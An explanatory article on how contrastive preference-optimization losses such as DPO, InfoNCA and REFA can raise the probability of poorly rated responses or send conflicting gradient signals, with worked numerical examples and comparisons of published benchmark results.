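# When contrastive preference losses raise the probability of poor responses and send conflicting training signals

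## How preference losses turn ratings into changes in probability

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using ratings, rankings, or judgements that one response is better than another. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. A loss function computes the number that training reduces. Many of the loss functions used in preference optimization are contrastive, which means they depend on the relative, not absolute, sizes of the model's probabilities for several responses.

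Lowering a contrastive preference loss can make a poorly rated response more probable or a well-rated one less probable, and the updates for different responses to the same prompt can partly cancel. When these effects occur depends on the form of the loss, the ratings, and how changing the model's parameters to adjust one response's probability affects the others.

### The probability of a response

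A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.67, has a log-probability of about −40 and a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. Adding 1 to the log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

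Every long response is improbable, so preference training uses the change in a response's probability. To measure this change, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The log-ratio starts at zero and turns positive if the response becomes more likely.

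### From ratings to pairs

In the public data set *UltraFeedback*, the judgements come from GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received the four responses to an instruction together, because its standards might have varied between separate runs. Averaging the four scores gives one rating per response.

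Many losses accept only pairs of a chosen response (the better-rated of the two) and a rejected one. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work usually paired the best response to a prompt with a random one of the rest, which discards the ratings and the remaining responses. Developers of recent models build pairs in other ways. For *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a Russian reasoning model, developers sampled 16 responses per instruction from the fine-tuned model, scored them with a reward model (a network that predicts ratings), and paired the highest with the lowest. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, developers had another language model score the responses against written rubrics.

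A preference pair records only which of two responses was rated higher, so the rejected response can have a high rating and the chosen one a low rating. For example, a response rated 4.5 is rejected when paired with one rated 5, and a response rated 2 is chosen when paired with one rated 1.

### The DPO loss

The best-known loss for such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons, such as matches between teams. The formula gives each response a hidden reward r and sets the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B at

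P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method that DPO simplifies, uses this formula to fit a reward model. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the reference model, and a coefficient called beta sets the price of moving away. The second problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/beta) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

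r = beta × log-ratio + beta × log Z,

where Z is the rescaling factor. Z is a sum over all possible responses, too expensive to compute in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains of each reward is the response's score, beta times its log-ratio, and the loss for one pair is

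loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, at a margin of 0 and approaches zero as the margin grows.

Developers still use the method in several forms. The training recipe of *Olmo 3* (2025), another family of open models, applies DPO to between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs and divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. With this division, its beta of 5 multiplies the total log-ratio of a 500-token response by 0.01. Other losses drop the reference model and score a response by its log-probability, often averaged over tokens.

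### A difference without a level

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. The table uses beta = 0.1 and a pair of responses whose log-probabilities under the reference model are −40 and −42. It compares the starting point with three states that the model might later reach.

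| State of the model | Chosen: log-probability (score) | Rejected: log-probability (score) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 (0) | −42 (0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −38 (+0.2) | −50 (−0.8) | 1 | 0.313 |
| Both down | −45 (−0.5) | −57 (−1.5) | 1 | 0.313 |
| Both up | −28 (+1.2) | −40 (+0.2) | 1 | 0.313 |

The three later states have the same loss. Yet with both down, the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than at the start, and with both up, the rejected response is about 7 times more likely. (In the length-normalized form of *Olmo 3* the invariance holds for the scores. Equal shifts in the two log-probabilities cancel only if the responses are equally long.)

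Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. They use a softened version of DPO whose labels allow a 1-in-11 chance that the rejected response is really the better one, which makes the optimal margin finite. With beta = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the optimum requires only that the chosen response be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. (The paper mistakenly prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would give a ratio of 5.) The two probabilities can't rise indefinitely because their sum can't exceed one, but they can get arbitrarily close to zero while keeping the same ratio.

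This drift occurs in real training runs. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a set of dialogue preferences from Anthropic. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses fell by 26.35, so the margin between them grew by 14.45.

Rafailov and colleagues knew of the invariance and had a reason to think it harmless. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal model, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, which fixes their level. This argument holds when a comparison covers every possible response. Comparisons in the training data cover only two or four, so the probabilities of the other responses can change to offset any shift in those few. Guo and colleagues make this precise by splitting the DPO loss into a part that depends on the preferences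 and a regularizing part that does not. Any optimum the loss has also fixes the level if the regularizing part covers all responses, but not if it covers only the labelled pairs, as in ordinary DPO.

### Shares and advantages

With four rated responses per prompt, a loss can use all of them at once. The usual tool is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. A softmax over the model's scores for the K candidates gives each response its model share. A softmax over the ratings, after division by a temperature tau, gives its target share. Chen and colleagues built a loss called InfoNCA from the two:

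loss = −Σ (target share × log of model share),

summed over the candidates. It is smallest when the model shares equal the target shares.

Suppose the four responses have ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1. At tau = 1 their target shares are about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. At tau = 4 they are 38%, 30%, 18% and 14%, because a higher temperature makes the shares more even. As tau approaches zero, the top response's target share approaches 100%, and Chen and colleagues show that the loss for two candidates then becomes the DPO loss. Because a share is only a proportion within the list, a response that the model would write once in a billion billion attempts can have a share of 70%. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the shares unchanged, so the invariance of DPO extends to any number of candidates.

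Reinforcement learning compares responses differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model being trained writes a group of responses to each question, 64 in that paper's experiments. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets that same advantage. Rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58, which gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. A positive advantage means only that a response scored above its group's mean (*OR Else*, 2026).

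### The net push, and one step of DPO

We can compare these methods by the net push on each response, which is minus the derivative of the whole loss with respect to that response's score. If the net push is positive, raising the score slightly would lower the loss. A response can appear in the loss more than once, for instance in several pairs, and the net push sums the contributions from each appearance.

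*DeepSeekMath* uses a closely related quantity, the gradient coefficient, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning it is always 1, so every example response gets the same upward push. In GRPO it is the advantage plus a term that holds the model near the reference. A contrastive loss doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, so the net pushes on the candidates must sum to zero. An upward push on one response therefore always comes with a downward push on another.

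For DPO, the net push is σ(−margin) on the chosen response's score and −σ(−margin) on the rejected response's score. At the start of training in the example above, both scores are 0 and σ(0) = 1/2, so the pushes are +0.5 and −0.5. Each score is beta times a log-ratio, so the pushes on the log-probabilities are beta times as large, here +0.05 and −0.05. The size of the push on each score shrinks from 0.5 to 0.27 at a margin of 1, and to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Guo and colleagues point out that this shrinking depends only on the margin. If the chosen response has lost probability by the time the margin is large, the loss does almost nothing to restore it.

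If each log-probability could be adjusted independently, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would raise the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −39.95 and lower that of the rejected response from −42 to −42.05. The chosen response would become about 5% more likely and the rejected one about 5% less likely.

A training step can't adjust each response's probability separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. A DPO step moves the parameters along the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability (the direction that raises it fastest) minus the gradient of the rejected response's. Two answers to the same prompt tend to have much in common, so their gradients overlap, and pushing on one response also moves the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the change in each response's log-probability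 depends on the other's gradient, which is why both can rise or fall together even though the loss pushes them in opposite directions.

### What it means to raise a low-rated response

Critics often object that contrastive losses favour poor responses. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), for example, argues that a loss like InfoNCA may require a model to keep giving undesirable responses a non-trivial probability, because the loss is smallest when the model's shares match the targets. But each target fixes a response's share, which can move differently from its probability.

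A low-rated response can gain share among the candidates while becoming less likely. Suppose four candidates start with equal scores, so each has a 25% share. If the low-rated one's score falls by 0.5 while the other three scores fall by 1, its share rises to 35%. With beta at 0.1, the model is then about 150 times less likely to produce it than before.

Conversely, a response's own log-probability can rise while its share of the pair shrinks. In the table's last row, the rejected response becomes 7 times more likely even though its share drops from 50% to 27%. This harms the model's users more directly, because the model now writes the rejected response more often.

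Poor responses that appear nowhere in the data can also become more likely. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) stresses, so unlisted responses gain whatever probability the listed ones lose in total. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The loss contains no score for unlisted responses and does not directly raise or lower their probability, so neither the margin nor the shares reflect their rise.

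## Soft rating targets: when a low-rated response is pushed up

InfoNCA, the loss that compares model shares with target shares, gives every candidate a target share above zero, even one with the worst possible rating. The net push on a response is positive exactly when its model share is below its target share, so the loss can teach a model to write poor responses, as critics have concluded, but only under that condition. The worst candidate in a list never starts training in that state when the loss uses a reference model, but it easily can when the loss doesn't.

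### Where the target shares come from

Chen and colleagues derived InfoNCA from noise-contrastive estimation, a method that trains a model to tell real data from noise. The name is adapted from InfoNCE, a version of that method that compares many candidates at once and is common in image and text models, and the A stands for alignment.

The derivation starts from an imaginary guessing game with K responses to a prompt, in random order. One response comes from the best model, and the other K − 1 come from the reference model. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/tau), where r is the response's rating, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A player who sees only the ratings has to guess which response came from the best model.

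If it was response i, the probability of seeing this particular collection is the best model's probability of i times the reference probabilities of all the others. We can rewrite that as

(best probability of i / reference probability of i) × (product of all K reference probabilities).

The product is the same whichever response is the special one, so it cancels when we compare the possibilities. The ratio in front equals e^(r/tau) divided by a rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt and cancels too. The chance that response i came from the best model is therefore

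e^(r_i/tau) / Σ e^(r_j/tau),

which is its target share. Putting the model in training in place of the best model gives the model share by the same steps. Minimizing the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares trains the model to make the same guesses as a player who knows the ratings.

A target share of 3% therefore means a 3% chance that this response, out of the K on the list, was the one from the best model. It doesn't mean that the model being trained should write that response 3% of the time.

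Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss leads to the best model. The proof assumes that the candidates come from the reference model. They trained on *UltraFeedback*, whose responses come from other models, so in practice the guarantee is only a guide. They also estimate the rescaling factor from the K candidates alone, and the estimate improves as K grows.

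In the working version of the loss, a response's score is beta times its log-ratio. When the shares match, beta × log-ratio equals r/tau plus a constant, so the trained model multiplies reference probabilities by e^(r/(beta × tau)). The product of beta and tau acts as the penalty coefficient for moving away from the reference model. Chen and colleagues set both to 0.01 by default, which makes the coefficient only 0.0001.

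### DPO as the limiting case

With two candidates, the better response's model share is e^s1/(e^s1 + e^s2), where s1 and s2 are the scores. Dividing top and bottom by e^s1 turns this into σ(margin). The better response's target share is likewise σ(rating gap/tau). As tau approaches zero, that target approaches 1 and the worse response's term vanishes, leaving −log σ(margin), which is the DPO loss.

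The two-candidate case also shows what soft targets change. The net push on the worse response is

σ(−rating gap/tau) − σ(−margin),

which turns positive once the margin exceeds the rating gap divided by tau. For responses rated 8 and 2 at tau = 2, that happens at a margin of 3. From then on, the loss raises the response rated 2 and lowers the one rated 8. In DPO the threshold is infinite, so the loss never pushes a rejected response's score up. (The softened DPO described earlier, whose labels allow a 1-in-11 chance of error, does have a finite threshold, at a margin of log 10, or about 2.3.)

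### The criticism, one term at a time

Gupta and colleagues make their case against InfoNCA in the appendices of *REFA*. They drop the reference model, so that a response's score is its log-probability, and split the loss into one term per response:

term i = −(target share of i) × log(model share of i).

They then differentiate each term separately with respect to the scores. Term i pushes response i up by t_i × (1 − p_i) and every other response j down by t_i × p_j, where t is the target share and p is the model share.

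Gupta and colleagues conclude that the loss has two weaknesses, which they label W1 and W2. W1 is that the loss encourages low-rated responses, because each term raises the probability of its own response, whatever the rating, as long as the target share is above zero. W2 is that good responses get contradictory signals, because the term for each one lowers the probability of the others. They therefore propose a replacement loss that contrasts above-average responses with the rest.

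The lemmas about single terms are correct, though one has an unnecessary condition. It assumes that response i's probability is small enough, but term i raises the probability of response i whatever its current value, provided the other candidates have some probability too. The problem is the inference from single terms to the whole loss. A training step follows the gradient of the sum, and every response appears in all K terms.

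### Adding the terms up

The upward push on response i from its own term is t_i × (1 − p_i). The other terms push it down by p_i times the sum of their target shares, which is p_i × (1 − t_i). Subtracting gives

net push on response i = t_i − p_i,

the target share minus the model share. *REFA* contains this result too, in an appendix that precedes the term-by-term analysis, and Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, prove it as a lemma. A response rises when its model share is too small for its rating and falls when its model share is too large. Its own term always pushes up, but this doesn't settle the direction.

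One example in *REFA* has four responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2. At tau = 2, their target shares are 0.575, 0.349, 0.047 and 0.029. With a reference model, all log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so each response has a model share of 0.25. The net pushes are +0.325, +0.099, −0.203 and −0.221, which move both good responses up and both poor ones down. For the response rated 2, its own term pushes it up by about 0.02, while the other three terms push it down by about 0.24.

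If each score could move independently, the scores would settle at +1.5, +1, −1 and −1.5, which is each rating minus the average of 5, divided by tau. The loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.93. (Chen and colleagues write that it reaches 0 when the scores match the ratings. With soft targets, its minimum is the entropy of the target shares, which is above zero.)

The worst response on a list can never rise at the first step of training with a reference model. The target shares sum to one, so the smallest can't be above 1/K, which is every response's model share at the start. If all the ratings are equal, there is no push at all. More generally, a response rises at the first step if its rating exceeds

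tau × log(average of e^(r/tau) over the candidates).

This threshold is 6.3 in the example. It always lies between the average rating and the top rating, approaching the average at high temperatures and the top at low ones.

### Lists in which every response is poor

That protection applies to the worst response on a list, not to every response that is poor in absolute terms. The softmax depends only on differences between ratings. Suppose the four candidates are rated 3, 2, 1 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 10. At tau = 2, the target shares are 0.427, 0.259, 0.157 and 0.157. If the model starts with equal shares of 0.25, the response rated 3 gets a push of +0.177 and the one rated 2 gets +0.009. Both responses are poor, but the loss pushes both up from the first step, even with a reference model.

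*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) applies the same rule, target share minus model share, to reinforcement learning. Kaddour acknowledges that the method can only move probability among the candidates it has. The method also standardizes the scores in each group, as GRPO does, so a trivial difference in score can produce a large push. If one of eight responses scores 0.001 and the others score 0, and the model gives all eight the same probability, that response's target share is about 0.75, compared with a model share of 0.125.

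InfoNCA shares this weakness with DPO and every other loss that only compares candidates. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving out prompts for which no candidate is good enough.

### Training without a reference model

Without a reference model, the initial model shares depend only on the probabilities the model already assigns to the responses. After supervised fine-tuning, a model may already assign much higher probabilities to the good responses. Suppose the log-probabilities of the responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2 are −40, −40.46, −43.69 and −44.79. Their model shares are then about 0.60, 0.38, 0.015 and 0.005.

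Both poor responses are now below their targets, and both good ones are above theirs. The table compares the two versions of the loss from this starting point, with tau = 2 and beta = 1. The final columns for each version show the result if the log-probabilities can move independently until the net pushes reach zero. "Final share" is a response's share of the four responses' total probability.

| Rating | Share of probability at start | No reference: net push | No reference: final share | No reference: probability multiplied by | With reference: net push | With reference: final share | With reference: probability multiplied by |
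|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | −0.025 | 0.575 | 0.48 | +0.325 | 0.721 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.031 | 0.349 | 0.46 | +0.099 | 0.277 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.015 | +0.032 | 0.047 | 1.6 | −0.203 | 0.0015 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.005 | +0.024 | 0.029 | 2.9 | −0.221 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |

Without the reference model, training makes the best response about half as likely and the worst nearly three times as likely, which is the harm W1 describes. With the reference model, training on the same ratings from the same starting model has the opposite effect.

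Gupta and colleagues also criticize the reference model. They show that it shifts the end point, making the final probabilities proportional to the target share times the reference probability rather than to the target share alone. They consider this a bias and recommend removing it. In the table, though, this bias protects the good responses. It preserves what the model learned in fine-tuning and adds the ratings on top, whereas the reference-free loss replaces the model's preferences among the four responses with the much milder preferences implied by the ratings.

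The temperature matters as much as the reference model. At tau = 1, the target shares become 0.726, 0.267, 0.005 and 0.002. Starting from the same model shares of 0.60, 0.38, 0.015 and 0.005, the reference-free loss now pushes down both poor responses and the response rated 7, and pushes up only the one rated 8.

### Long responses

Raw sequence probabilities make the problem much worse, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. *REFA* includes a lemma showing that if two responses have the same average log-probability per token, the shorter one is more probable. At an average of −0.4 per token, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −40 and a 120-token response has one of −48, so the shorter response is about 3,000 times as likely.

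Gupta and colleagues use the lemma to warn that their loss would favour short responses if it used raw probabilities. Under InfoNCA, the lemma also implies that a long response has a model share of almost zero whatever its quality, so its share is below its target and the loss raises its probability.

Suppose that the responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2 have 100, 110, 150 and 200 tokens, all with the same average log-probability of −0.4 per token. Their total log-probabilities are then −40, −44, −60 and −80. The model shares are 0.982 for the response rated 8, 0.018 for the one rated 7, and about two billionths for the two poor ones together. At tau = 2, the net pushes are −0.407, +0.331, +0.047 and +0.029, so the best response is pushed down and the other three are pushed up.

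These pushes also last a long time. The log-probability of the response rated 2 starts 40 below that of the response rated 8, and the targets require a gap of only 3. If the log-probabilities moved independently with beta = 1, training would stop only when the best response had become about 2 million times less likely and the worst about 6 billion times more likely.

A reference model removes this effect at the start of training, because every log-ratio starts at zero regardless of length. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens also removes it, and Gupta and colleagues consider this essential when there is no reference model. The four responses in this example would then have equal scores, and the net pushes would be the same as with a reference model. With beta = 1, the loss would then raise the response rated 2 only if its tokens were, on average, less than one-eleventh as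 likely as those of the other three.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without either safeguard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on *UltraFeedback* and tested it on MT-bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The model scored 6.45 before preference training and 7.63 after InfoNCA with a reference model. When raw log-probabilities replaced the log-ratios, the score fell to 4.65, and the model moved about nine times as far from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Adding an imitation term to the reference-free loss raised the score to 7.15.

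W1 probably doesn't explain this collapse. At the paper's default temperature of 0.01, low-rated responses have almost no target share, so the loss does little to raise their probability. The result is better evidence that raw sequence probabilities are a bad basis for comparison and that training needs something to limit how far the model drifts.

Removing the reference model does not always hurt performance. Two papers from largely the same team tested InfoNCA on the same base models, also trained on *UltraFeedback*. Both report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta and colleagues report 14.8% for Mistral and 15.9% for Llama 3 with a reference model. *REFA*, a framework built on length-normalized scores, reports 20.4% and 22.8% without one. The papers may differ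 in other settings, but the gap suggests that length matters more than the reference model.

### Whether good responses hold each other back

To test W2, we can follow the first repair that Gupta and colleagues consider and delete the terms for the responses rated 3 and 2. These responses stay in the denominators of the model shares, so the loss can still push them down. Starting from equal shares at tau = 2, the response rated 7 gets a push of −0.144 from the term for the response rated 8 and +0.262 from its own term, for a net push of +0.118. The net push is +0.344 for the response rated 8 and −0.231 for each of the responses rated 3 and 2.

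The conflicting loss terms for the two good responses set the ratio at which their shares settle. As the poor responses' shares shrink towards zero, the good ones' shares approach 0.62 and 0.38, a ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Within this pair, the loss pushes a response down only when its share is larger than this ratio allows. This limit is useful to a developer who wants varied answers, because it stops the top response from taking all the probability.

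W2 becomes a real obstacle when the temperature is low compared with the gap between good ratings. If the poor terms are deleted and the four responses start with equal shares, the response rated 7 rises only if e^(−1/tau) is greater than 1/3, which requires a tau above 0.91. At tau = 0.5, its share of the two remaining targets is only 0.12, so it falls from the first step. At Chen and colleagues' default of 0.01, any response rated clearly below the best one falls, however good it is.

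W1 and W2 therefore require opposite temperature settings. Lowering the temperature removes the support for poor responses, but also for good responses that are not the best.

The experiments in *REFA* give some idea of how much W2 matters. One variant keeps only the term for the single best response, so it pushes down all the others, including the good ones. If competition between good responses were a serious problem, this variant should do badly. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The base models were trained on existing responses, and the instruction-tuned models were trained on new responses they generated themselves.

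| Model | InfoNCA without a reference model | Only the best response's term | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 20.4% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 22.8% | 25.5% | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 30.2% | 33.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 42.8% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The variant with a single term matched or beat InfoNCA on all four models. On three of them, it also came within a percentage point of the replacement loss, although that loss was designed to let the probabilities of good responses rise together. Competition between good responses therefore seems to have done little harm. The comparison supports W1 more, because both alternatives drop the terms for low-rated responses and mostly do better than InfoNCA. The test is rough, however, because the variants also weight the responses differently.

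### Why a rise can be a correction

The best argument for soft targets comes from the optimization problem they solve. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model maximizes the average rating minus a penalty, which is a positive coefficient times the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The best model still gives some probability to every poor response that the reference model could write, because as a response's probability approaches zero, the reduction in penalty per unit of probability restored grows without limit, while the loss in average rating per unit stays bounded.

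Kaddour proves a version of this for a list of candidates. The target in that paper is

target share of i = (old share of i) × e^(u_i/eta), rescaled to sum to one,

where u is the standardized score, eta is the temperature, and the old share comes from the model as it was when it wrote the responses. This target is the only set of shares that maximizes the average u minus eta times the KL divergence from the old shares. The objective is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula.

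Suppose the four responses are rated 8, 7, 3 and 2, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the KL penalty has a weight of 2. If training goes too far and reaches probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.015 and 0.005, the average rating is 7.51 and the KL divergence is 0.62, so the penalized total is 7.51 − 2 × 0.62, or about 6.27. At the target probabilities, the average rating is only 7.24, but the divergence is also lower, at 0.46, and the total is 6.33, so raising the probability of the two poor responses improves the model by this measure.

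This defence is sound if the developer wants to make that trade-off to stay close to the reference model. A developer might, because ratings contain errors and a model optimized too heavily for them can get worse in ways they don't capture. A developer who thinks the trade-off gives up too much can lower tau or beta.

The defence fails for the reference-free loss. Its target shares are the ones Kaddour's formula gives when all the old shares are equal. The loss therefore penalizes the model for departing from equal probabilities for the listed responses, regardless of their lengths or how unlikely they were before. Developers have no reason to want this. If a fine-tuned model already avoids poor answers, the loss treats them as suppressed too much and makes them more likely.

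Kaddour tested this anchor with small transformers trained to reverse sequences made up of two distinct symbols. The model made eight attempts per prompt and earned a reward only if the entire output was right. On sequences ten symbols long, the full method ended with errors in 7.4% of outputs. Without the old shares in the target, the error rate was above 99%.

The share condition may explain this. A model that guesses at random among the 1,024 possible outputs gets all eight attempts wrong more than 99% of the time, and the scores in such a group are all equal. With the anchor, the target equals the old shares and there is no push at first, as Kaddour notes. Without it, every wrong answer has a target share of 1/8, so the loss raises the probability of the less likely wrong answers and lowers that of the more likely ones. Nearly all the early updates would then only move probability from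 some wrong answers to others.

### Adding lower-rated responses to the training data

Poor responses can also be useful in training. Chen and colleagues kept the highest-rated response to each *UltraFeedback* prompt and varied the number of lower-rated ones included with it. The table shows the results for InfoNCA, with MT-bench scores out of 100 and win rates on the older version of AlpacaEval.

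| Responses per prompt | MT-bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7% |
| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2% |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4% |

Both measures were higher with four responses than with two, although the win rate dipped slightly at three. Chen and colleagues report that the gain from two to four also held across other values of beta and tau. This gain contradicts the idea that only the best response in a data set matters.

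The evidence is less clear on whether InfoNCA also beats DPO. Chen and colleagues found that InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-bench, compared with 7.34 for a DPO model trained on the best response and one other chosen at random. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta and colleagues found that InfoNCA scored slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 14.8% against 16.6% for Mistral and 15.9% against 16.9% for Llama 3.

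The results for two to four responses provide little evidence about W1 because of the temperature. The four-response scores are the same as the paper's main results, for which the default tau is 0.01. At that setting, a response rated one point below the best has a target share of about e^−100, so the extra responses served almost entirely as examples to push down, much as rejected responses do in DPO.

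Chen and colleagues ran a more relevant test, varying tau from 0.01 to 3.33. At 3.33, the softest setting, a response rated 2 in a list with others rated 8, 7 and 3 has a target share of 0.08, which is far from negligible. MT-bench scores depended less on tau than on beta. Because these runs used a reference model, the worst response in each list started with a model share well above its target even at the softest setting, so the loss initially pushed it down.

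## Splitting candidates at their average rating

Gupta and colleagues found two weaknesses in InfoNCA, W1 and W2, which both come from giving each response its own term in the loss. To fix them, they use a single comparison between the responses rated above the list's average and all the others. This loss raises the model's score for every above-average response and lowers it for every other response, whatever share of probability the model currently gives each one. But the average depends on the list, so a poor response can still be rated above it.

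### From one winner to a group

Gupta and colleagues reach this loss in steps. After deleting the terms for low-rated responses, which leaves the good ones competing, they keep only the term for the best response:

loss = −log(model share of the best response).

The net push on the best response is 1 minus its model share, and the net push on each other response is minus its model share. If responses rated 8, 7, 3 and 2 start with equal shares, the best one gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, so the response rated 7 falls as fast as the one rated 2. Gupta and colleagues give the example of responses rated 8, 8, 1 and 1, where this loss has to push down one of two equally good responses.

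Their next step puts every above-average response in the numerator:

loss = −log(Σ e^score over the good responses / Σ e^score over all responses).

The fraction is the good group's total model share, which is the probability of drawing a good candidate when each candidate's chance is proportional to e^score. With one response in each group, the fraction is σ(margin) and the loss is the DPO loss.

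*Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO) uses this loss with a reference model, so its scores are beta times the log-ratio. REFA-Dynamic, the main method in *REFA*, has no reference model and scores each response by beta times its average log-probability per token. It also multiplies the other responses' terms in the denominator by a constant, gamma, between 2 and 4. A separate penalty discourages the model from ending a response early. Both methods count a response rated at the average as bad. If all the ratings are equal, there is no good group, and MPO skips the prompt.

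### Why the signs never change

Let G be the sum of e^score over the good responses and Z the sum over all of them. The loss is log Z − log G. The derivative of log Z with respect to response i's score is e^score / Z, which is its model share p_i. The derivative of log G is e^score / G for a good response and zero for any other. If P is the good group's total share, then e^score / G equals p_i / P, and the net pushes are

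good response: p_i/P − p_i = p_i × (1 − P)/P

any other response: −p_i.

Because P lies between 0 and 1, every good response gets a positive push and every bad response gets a negative one. The positive pushes sum to 1 − P, the bad group's total share, and the negative pushes sum to −(1 − P), so the two cancel.

The table shows the losses applied to the list from the previous section, first with equal shares and then with those of a fine-tuned model that already gives the good responses larger shares. The last column repeats the pushes from reference-free InfoNCA at tau = 2.

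| Rating | Equal shares: best against all | Equal shares: split at average | Fine-tuned model's share | Best against all | Split at average | InfoNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.012 | −0.025 |
| 7 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.38 | −0.38 | +0.008 | −0.031 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.015 | −0.015 | −0.015 | +0.032 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | +0.024 |

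For the fine-tuned model, InfoNCA pushes the probabilities of all four responses in the wrong direction. Comparing the best response with all the others devotes nearly the whole update to lowering the probability of the response rated 7. Splitting at the average rating pushes all four in the right direction, and the pushes are small because the model has little left to correct. Gamma makes the pushes larger without changing their direction. With equal shares, gamma = 2 increases them from 0.25 to 0.33.

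Both papers prove that the loss approaches its minimum only as the probabilities of the bad responses approach zero. The good responses' probabilities can't rise above 1, so the gap between the two groups can widen without limit only if the bad responses' probabilities approach zero. But long before that point, both groups' probabilities can rise or fall together, because the loss still depends only on differences between scores, as DPO's does.

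### How much the split improves results

On AlpacaEval 2, REFA-Dynamic beat the reference-free InfoNCA by 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points on the four models in the previous section. The next table shows the same comparison on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions for which a judge compares the model's answers with a baseline model's.

| Model | InfoNCA | Best against all | REFA-Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
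| Mistral 7B, base | 14.2% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 20.2% | 26.5% | 25.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 38.9% | 43.2% | 44.7% |

REFA-Dynamic again does better than InfoNCA on every model. Gupta and colleagues also report standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 on the instruction-tuned models. In that analysis, the gap for Llama 3 is 6.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 on each method's score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. The gap for Mistral is 2.3 points, with standard errors of about 1.5, which is weak evidence of a difference. These errors account for variation across evaluation questions but not between training runs.

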